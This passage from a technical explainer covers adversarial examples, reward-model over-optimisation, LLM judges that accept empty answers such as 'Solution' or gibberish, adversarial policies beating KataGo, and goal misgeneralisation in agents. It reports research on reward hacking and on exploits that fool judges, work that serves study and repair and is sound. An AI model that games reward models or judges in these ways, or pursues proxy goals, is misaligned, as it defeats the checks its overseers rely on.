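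Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They took a network trained on adversarial inputs and built new training pictures that produced the same internal activity in it as the originals. They found that a network trained in the ordinary way on the new pictures got 21.9% right under an attack that reduced one trained on the originals to 0%. Since only the pictures had changed, the data must be part of the cause of the vulnerability. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, a network trained on the new pictures got only 2.0% right, and they found that it had gone back to using non-robust features.

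### Attacks that work on other networks

An alteration computed for one network often fools others, even ones with a different design or different training pictures. This is called *transfer*. It lets an attacker prepare a picture on their own network and use it against one whose weights they can't see. It also suggests that the networks share a weakness, because random quirks of separate networks would seldom coincide.

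Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Averaging several networks helped little. An attack on one network in a group of twelve gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, and an attack on all twelve raised it to 91.1%.

Non-robust features would explain why attacks made for one network also fool others, since networks trained on data from the same source are likely to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training networks of five designs on the pictures with shifted labels. Attacks made for the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

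### Attacks that teach nothing

The experiment with wrong labels drew several objections. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that don't seem to use any real pattern. Each step pushed one network towards a chosen wrong class while pushing ten others, trained from different random seeds, towards the correct class. These pictures fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks of the same size. Nakkiran then used these attacks to repeat the relabelling experiment with shifted classes. The network trained on the relabelled pictures got 2.5% of untouched photographs right, compared with 23.7% when the pictures came from ordinary attacks. It had learned to match the shifted labels to what people would see in the pictures, so it mostly labelled cats as deer.

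Nakkiran also found adversarial inputs for networks trained on data with no such patterns. Each picture was all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule based on brightness could still classify the pictures correctly if every pixel changed by 0.9, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. A network trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost all test pictures after a change of 0.01. If training stopped after one pass through the data, the network resisted such changes, so the fault came from memorising the wrong labels.

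In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial inputs come from useful patterns. They argued that fixing a network's quirks won't remove the inputs that do come from such patterns. They also noted that Nakkiran's attacks fitted their account of transfer, since the attacks from which a new network learned nothing were the ones that didn't transfer.

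Another objection is that an attack towards "deer" may slightly strengthen features that people do recognise, and a new network could learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier only on features that small changes provably can't reverse. It reached 23.5% accuracy using the altered pictures with random wrong labels, so visible features may account for part of that result. With the shifted labels it got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the objection doesn't apply to the stronger version of the experiment.

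Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the second network was just copying the first through the labels. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right on 63.1% of test pictures, then had it label the training set and kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled pictures was right on 49.7% of the test set. So a network can learn a lot from another network's errors without any perturbation, which makes learning from wrong labels less surprising. But Nakkiran's pictures also had labels that matched the first network's answers, and the second network learned almost nothing useful from them. Copying answers is therefore not enough, and Engstrom and colleagues point out that the second network must be copying some features that work on new photographs.

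According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), Li and colleagues objected in 2023 that non-robust features help when a network learns from labels but not across other ways of learning. This would make them shortcuts for predicting labels rather than general knowledge about the objects. *Natural Jammers* also reports that these features can mislead a network without any attack, and identifies ordinary test photographs on which networks trained to resist attacks do better than standard ones.

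### Features that share space

The other account starts from how a network stores features. Each layer passes on a fixed list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. If every feature needed its own dimension, a layer with 20 dimensions could store only 20 features. Networks can store more by representing each feature as a direction in the layer's space and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. This works well if few features are present at once, but it causes *interference*, where the presence of one feature slightly changes the network's measurement of others.

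Suppose 50 features each overlap with the feature "wing" by 0.1. If an ordinary picture contains two of them at full strength, they add 0.2 to the reading for "wing", and the network can learn to ignore readings that low. An attacker raises all 50 by 0.2. This increases the reading for "wing" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as much as if the picture contained a wing, although none of the 50 features has changed much.

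In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, storing more features than a network has dimensions, makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They used small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each one appears rarely, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 in one version of the test. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

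Conversely, they found that training small networks on adversarial inputs reduced superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoder reconstructed the activity of attack-resistant networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. Projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger rise fits the superposition account, but an attack that added many weak, real patterns to a picture might also activate more features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't determine how much of its vulnerability superposition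 causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack interference should produce. Their artificial task gives a network some evidence for each of several classes and asks which class has the most. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads classes j and k, the best small change for turning answer j into k is proportional to

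Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, which converts a direction in the compressed layer into a change to the input. The formula changes the evidence for unrelated classes too if their directions overlap with the difference between w_k and w_j.

The researchers then ran projected gradient descent and compared the attacks it found with the formula, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Because the task has an exact rule, they could check that the altered input still belonged to its original class. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

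Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other, the best attack is the same for both. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the evidence for different classes was correlated. With no correlations, networks trained from different seeds arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes was correlated, 33% transferred. With correlations across all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

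The evidence from photographs is weaker. The researchers trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions but only 0.16 with 10. The 2-dimensional network was also much less accurate (58.7% compared with 89.3%). In networks without a narrow layer, penalising large weights more heavily reduced the number of dimensions that the networks effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

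### A fault in the data or in the network

The two accounts explain some of the same observations for different reasons.

| Observation | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks transfer | Networks learn the same patterns from similar data | Similar data lead to similar arrangements of features |
| Altered pictures with wrong labels teach a new network | The alterations contain patterns that predict the class | The alterations may combine features that are useful on ordinary pictures |
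| Some attacks neither transfer nor teach | Not explained | Possible if the interference is peculiar to one network |
| Attacks fail when a small network has enough dimensions | Not explained | Predicted |
| Building new training pictures makes a network more resistant | Predicted | Possible if the new pictures contain fewer features to store |

The superposition explanation in the second row comes from Gorton and Lewis, who didn't test it. Ilyas and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they designed the experiment to find out whether the alterations contain useful patterns.

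If adversarial perturbations exploit faint patterns that do predict the labels, then the training data has an unintended explanation. A rule based on those patterns fits the labelled photographs about as well as one based on ears and tails, but the two rules give different labels to an altered photograph. A larger network could learn the same patterns, and more photographs from the same source would still fit the rule. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses that such patterns help predict the labels of new photographs and are not noise peculiar to one training set. They count as unintended because people want a classifier to ignore changes that they can't see.

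Superposition is less clearly a case of a network learning an unintended explanation of its training data. In the task that Stevinson and colleagues designed, one exact rule determines the labels, but the network has too few dimensions to apply it correctly to every input. The network learns an approximation that is right on more than 95% of ordinary inputs, and the attack finds inputs on which the approximation fails. The learned rule differs from the intended one, but more because the network lacks capacity than because the data is ambiguous. More dimensions would fix the problem, even with the same training examples.

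This difference suggests testing whether the attacks stop when a network has more dimensions than it needs. In the artificial task, they did. But ordinary ResNet18 classifiers have 512 dimensions before the output, far more than they need for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and ordinary attacks fooled Nakkiran's classifier 99.6% of the time. Overlap between ten classes squeezed into too few dimensions can't explain that result. Superposition could still be responsible if the many features in earlier layers interfere with each other, or if the network effectively uses far fewer dimensions than it has.

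### Signs of more than one cause

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks use patterns that other networks share. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different seeds. If an altered picture fooled the first network but barely changed the average answer of the other four, they counted it as a bug in the first network. When they limited the change in each pixel value to 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 network were bugs. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, so nearly all successful attacks at 8/255 also affected the other networks.

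The researchers also slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the altered pictures. Those from ordinary attacks kept their wrong classification 95.1% of the time, while those from attacks like Nakkiran's went back to the correct class 85.7% of the time.

The researchers then used a training method that favours weights that still work after small changes to them. At a perturbation size of 1/255, this reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But when they used the other networks to compute the perturbations, the average size needed to fool the attacked network stayed at 0.38. This is good evidence for at least two separate weaknesses, only one of which the training method reduced. Crawford and colleagues assume that the weakness the networks share consists of patterns in the data. This is less clear, because experiments by Stevinson and colleagues show that networks can also share an arrangement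 of features that causes interference.

The two accounts may also describe different parts of one process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, so that a small change could easily wipe out the weak ones. Training on adversarial inputs made the network discard exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while ordinary training discarded none of them at two of those settings. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network has fewer features left to store. If so, the drop in superposition that Gorton and Lewis observed may result from discarding non-robust features and not be the reason the networks became more resistant. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the network only had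 to reconstruct its inputs, so real classifiers may behave differently.

Neither account explains every adversarial input. In the two-spheres experiment, the classes differed only in distance from the centre, and the attack left each point's distance unchanged. The simpler network didn't have to squeeze the 500 coordinates into a smaller space, but a search could still find its errors. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes that adversarial inputs also arise because the set of inputs a network assigns to a class has too many dimensions.

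## How ordinary optimisation finds the same errors

An attacker who alters a photograph is looking for inputs on which a model errs, but a search for something useful can also find them. Developers often train one model to score outputs and then use another program to search for outputs with high scores. If the scoring model rates a few bad outputs too highly, the search will tend to pick those.

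### The best of many candidates

Suppose a model scores answers to a question. It scores 9,999 candidates in 10,000 correctly but gives top marks to the remaining one, which is worthless. No good answer gets marks that high. A program generates n random candidates and returns the one with the highest score. It returns a worthless answer whenever there is at least one among the n candidates, so the chance of this is

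1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen answer is worthless | Test accuracy of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | above 99.99% | 99.99% |

A test on 10,000 random candidates has a 37% chance of including no worthless answers, in which case it gives a perfect score. In the other 63% of cases, the test usually records only one or two errors, but a search through the same candidates returns a worthless answer.

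Some flawed scores do much less damage. Suppose the quality of candidate answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score among 10,000 candidates is about 4.3 on average, of which 3.4 is quality and 0.9 is error. The score overstates the chosen answer's quality, but that answer is still far better than a typical one. Searching harder becomes harmful when very large errors are more common than very good answers, as in the first example.

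### Reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a network to predict which answers people prefer. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. A *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a single number called its reward, learns from these choices. If one answer's reward is s points higher than another's, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the same formula as for a two-class classifier's confidence.

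A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead means 95%. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well, developers train the language model to write answers with high rewards.

This training can go much further than picking the best of many candidates, because it changes how likely the language model is to write each answer. It can end up with answers that the original model would almost never have written, and the reward model has hardly any comparisons to go on for those. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward,

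β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and original language models write the answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model has moved. Picking the best of 10,000 candidates gives a KL divergence of about 8 at most.

Wolf and colleagues measured what happens when training goes much further. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people, so they could check any answer against the preferences they were trying to capture. They trained a reward model about a hundredth of that size on the gold model's choices, then trained a small language model to get high rewards from the smaller reward model. When the language model's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200, its average gold score collapsed to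 below zero. At that distance, a typical answer from the trained model is about e^200, or 10^87, times as probable as it was under the original model.

Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who also found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score given by a better one. Researchers usually study the problem by comparing the two models' average rewards on held-out prompts. Wolf and colleagues point out that these averages miss differences among the highest rewards, which have the largest effect on training.

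### What a low average error guarantees

A reward model can have a very low average error and lead an optimiser to a very bad answer. This follows from a short mathematical argument. Let D be the distribution of answers in the training data for some prompt. Let R(x) be the true reward for answer x and R̂(x) the learned one, both between 0 and 1. The test error ε is the average of |R̂(x) − R(x)| over answers drawn from D. The *regret* is the true reward of the best answer minus that of the answer the optimiser chooses.

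Suppose a worthless answer b, with a true reward of 0, has a probability of 0.0001 under D, and the best answer has a true reward of 0.9. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct for every answer except b, whose learned reward is 1. The test error is only 0.0001 because b is rare. But b has the highest learned reward, so the optimiser selects it, and the regret is 0.9, the largest possible. The same construction works for any positive test error if some worthless answer is even rarer. It also works if every prompt has an answer like b.

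The argument assumes that the optimiser can choose any answer and that training could have produced any reward function with low error. It shows that such a reward function exists, not that training is likely to find it. A network's simplicity bias might rule out an isolated error on one answer, but it could also produce a systematic error on a class of rare answers.

Better coverage would rule out the problem in principle. If every answer has a probability of at least m under D, no single error can exceed ε/m, and the regret is at most 2ε/m. This guarantee is useless for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 words, so m can't be more than about 10^(−470).

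Limiting the optimiser is more practical. If the optimiser makes no answer more than C times as probable as it was under D, the average error on its answers is at most Cε. Its regret relative to the best optimiser within the same limit is at most 2Cε. Choosing the best of n candidates makes no answer more than n times as probable. With ten candidates and a test error of 0.0001, the average error on the chosen answers is therefore at most 0.001, which matches the 0.1% in the first row of the table.

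The KL penalty limits the average change rather than the largest one, so its protection can fail quite suddenly as β falls. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(R̂(x)/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the worthless answer has a learned reward of 1 and all the others have 0.5. At β = 0.1, the model gives the worthless answer 1.5% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises this to 69%. A developer who doesn't know how large the reward model's errors are can't tell in advance whether a particular β is low enough to cause this jump.

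### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models also serve as judges. The judge is often given a question, a correct reference answer and a response, and labels whether the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, were using Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, to reward another model in this way when the training collapsed. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct. Ordinary training had exposed the flaw without anyone trying to attack the judge.

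Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Solution" in four languages. None of these responses answers a question, so every acceptance is an error. The table shows how often each judge accepted them across five sets of questions, alongside its accuracy on VerifyBench, a hand-checked benchmark. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set.

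| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |

The first four judges score within 1.6 percentage points of each other on the benchmark, yet one accepts empty answers eleven times as often as another, a difference that can't be seen in their scores. How often a judge makes this error also depends on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on one general set of questions but accepted it 57.7% of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the newest judges.

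Larger judges did not reliably make fewer false acceptances. Among Qwen models of different sizes, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models judged well and had fairly low false acceptance rates, but the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason in writing and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the average rate for the 72-billion model to 50.9% but raised it for the 7-billion model from 12.6% to 40.4%.

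Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped much more on mathematics than on general reasoning. It cut the rate for the 72-billion model from 87.6% to 0% on a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Leaving out the question may help because a judge that sees it solves the problem itself, then compares the reference with its own solution instead of with the response. Zhao and colleagues don't settle the cause.

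They repaired the flaw by adding 20,000 examples to a judge's training data. To make each one, they had a model write a solution to a question, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on these and 160,000 ordinary examples accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and it scored 94.5% on VerifyBench. None of the ten was among the training examples, so the judge had not simply memorised which responses to reject.

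A search can find flaws that a fixed list misses. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports an automated search for short strings that make judges accept wrong answers. Across six openly available judges, the search found sets of strings that worked more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and data set. The earlier list of ten strings worked 54% to 72% of the time.

Reward models that give a number have similar flaws. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) tested the model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 got an average reward of 17.5. The researchers trained another model to get high rewards with text that was meaningless in every language, and its average was at least 33.6. Under the formula for preferences, a 16-point lead means the reward model predicts a person would almost certainly choose the gibberish. This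 search was designed to produce nonsense, so it shows how large the errors can be but not how often normal training would reach them.

### The Go program that loses to a weak player

A reward model might fail simply because human preferences are vague. The board game Go doesn't have this problem, because the rules determine who has won. The best Go programs also play far better than any person. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when researchers first attacked it, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

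In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent with a method much like KataGo's own, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones with more search. The researchers trained it only to win and did not tell it where KataGo was weak.

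The first opponent learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a second opponent, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

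The opponent that did this is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. Human experts have also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several top programs without help from a computer. KataGo had probably learned to judge whether a group is safe by a method that works in nearly all the positions it reaches against itself but fails on large rings. That method would be an unintended explanation of its training games.

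Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had begun to start at most a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from positions with rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. They trained new opponents against each repaired program.

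| Repaired program | New opponent's strategy | Visits | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | Tricking KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
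| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs worked against the attacks they were designed for. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier attacker, and it usually learned to beat the latest one in over 95% of games. More search also helped in some cases. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the opponent in the first row won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, and the one that used a long ring won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But KataGo had to learn each kind of ring almost separately, while people find them about equally easy to deal with. The opponent with the long ring needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat.

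The vision transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. Combining convolutional and transformer layers may still help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two and cut the success rate of the original ring attack from 70.4% to 23.9% on positions from 24 recorded games. Those games came from an existing attack, though, and Tseng's repaired programs also did well until they faced new attacks.

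By September 2026, the KataGo project had moved its public training run to transformer models. The new models are stronger for the same amount of computing, but the earlier results give little reason to expect that the change alone removed the weakness. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things.

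### Limited search and fresh labels

Developers can reduce these errors by stopping the search early, and by asking people to judge the new answers and then retraining the reward model. In the example with one worthless candidate in 10,000, stopping at ten candidates keeps the risk of choosing a worthless one at 0.1%. Labelling the answers that the search chooses also makes the flaw easier to find. If a developer labels 100 random candidates, there is only a 1% chance that they include a worthless one. If the developer instead labels 100 answers, each chosen from 100,000 candidates, nearly all of them will be worthless and the flaw will be obvious. After retraining, the worst remaining flaw may affect one candidate in a million, and the same search would then find it only 9.5% of the time.

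Wolf and colleagues tested this by repeating the cycle four times. In each round, the latest language model wrote new pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model chose between them, and a new reward model learned from the choices. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed with each round. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed above zero at KL divergences where it had collapsed in the first. Training on the comparisons from all the rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

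The most reliable way to start each round was to train the original language model afresh against the new reward model. A model carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Better labels therefore don't necessarily undo what a model has already learned from a flawed score.

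The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried. They used small models, and larger reward models might do better, as the larger of the two sizes they compared did. Their labels also came from a gold model that defined what counted as a good answer, so the gold model could never misjudge one. People can, and a language model may learn to predict their mistakes.

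The nine rounds of Go training are a harder test of the same idea, and their labels are correct because the rules decide each game. KataGo became harder to beat at high levels of search, but new opponents still found rings that it misjudged. The results differ partly because the Go program faced more optimisation pressure. Wolf and colleagues trained each language model for a fixed 6,000 steps, while the Go opponents kept training against one frozen program until they won or stopped improving. A developer who controls the optimiser can limit that pressure, but can't limit how long outsiders train against a released model.

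## When the unintended explanation is a different goal

In most of the last section's examples, an optimiser went wrong because a reward model or judge gave bad answers high scores. An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct, because more than one goal can explain its behaviour in training.

An agent is a program that takes actions in an environment. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for certain results, and training makes the actions that led to them more likely. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to an action. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. If the cheese is always in the top left corner, the policies of going to the cheese and going to the corner produce the same paths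 and earn the same rewards. The two policies differ only when the cheese is somewhere else.

Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*, meaning a goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system that was rewarded for the intended goal in training competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. A mouse that finds its way to an empty corner of an unfamiliar maze can still navigate but is pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a mouse that gets stuck behind a wall has failed for lack of ability.

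### Agents that kept their skills

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of error. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

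The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the system's critic, a component that estimated future reward during training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The two parts of the system had learned different proxies for the intended goal of reaching the coin.

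In another game, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies like this one because they are simpler than the intended goal or give the agent more frequent chances to succeed. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love.

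To tell whether an agent had learned the wrong goal or lacked ability, they calculated whether its path was more likely to come from a policy that pursues some goal or from one that does not. In a small grid, a path that led to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that got stuck. They define goal misgeneralisation as goal-directed behaviour that earns a low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low".

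*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem in a way that also covers systems trained without rewards. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but behave in a way that fits a different task. It need not represent a goal internally or want anything. One example is Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Every sample included at least one question, and when the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was before giving the right answer.

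In a more worrying example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and learned to follow an expert partner that visited them correctly. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and repeatedly lost points. It would have scored better by standing still. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner.

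An agent can also bring about the change that exposes its proxy goal. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably. It could recover because it was learning continuously, but not in a version where trees couldn't grow back once all of them were gone.

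### When the wrong goal counts as trained

These examples show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove when ordinary training permits it. They call each maze, with its walls, starting point and cheese, a *level*, and they scale the rewards so that the total for a level is between 0 and 1. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the highest possible intended reward by more than a threshold C, chosen in advance.

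Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share in later use. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Ordinary training maximises the average reward only approximately, so any policy whose average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best possible counts as trained.

By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, some policy counts as trained but, in later use, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and gets an intended reward more than βC below the best possible.

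The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level. This policy gets the highest possible intended reward on non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 on distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the average shortfall in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In later use, the policy loses more than C on a share β of levels, so it loses more than βC on average.

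Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.999. With a tolerance of 0.01, any policy that averages above 0.99 passes training, including this one. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of mazes in later use, the same policy averages 0.05.

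The theorem shows that such a policy counts as trained, but whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier to learn. In the proof, the policy loses more than αC on average in training, so it no longer counts as trained once αC is at least ε. A designer can therefore try to exclude it by adding levels that distinguish the two goals, which raises α, or by training more thoroughly, which lowers ε. But nobody knows the value of ε for a real training run, and a designer who hasn't thought of the proxy goal doesn't know α either.

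### Training on the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for the worst case instead of the average. Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible reward, now measured for a policy on each level. An adversary chooses the levels where the policy's regret is greatest, and training tries to minimize this regret. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 on any solvable maze where doing so misses the cheese. The adversary will therefore choose such mazes, however rare they were at first, until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

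According to Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average reward in later use is within ε of the best possible. This is true for every mix of the levels available to the adversary, so neither α nor β appears in the result. The proof relies on the policy being able to see the whole level, which means that some policy is best on every level and has a regret of 0 on each. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on each level and on average over any mix.

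If the adversary's choice is only within η of the worst case, the guarantee loosens to ε + η. It can weaken further if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse but have the cheese in different places. No policy can be best in both, so even an ideal one has some regret. A policy could then do unnecessarily badly in other mazes without raising its worst-case regret.

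An adversary that looked only for the lowest reward would be much less useful, because it could choose mazes where walls make the cheese unreachable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this. In most of their settings, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is 0 on an unsolvable maze.

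### Three grid worlds

Experiments tested the theorems in three worlds, each a maze on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and touching the dish ended the attempt even if the cheese was elsewhere. The third used keys and chests. Its ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and its distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Classifying levels as ordinary or distinguishing was approximate in this world, because the best route depends on where everything is.

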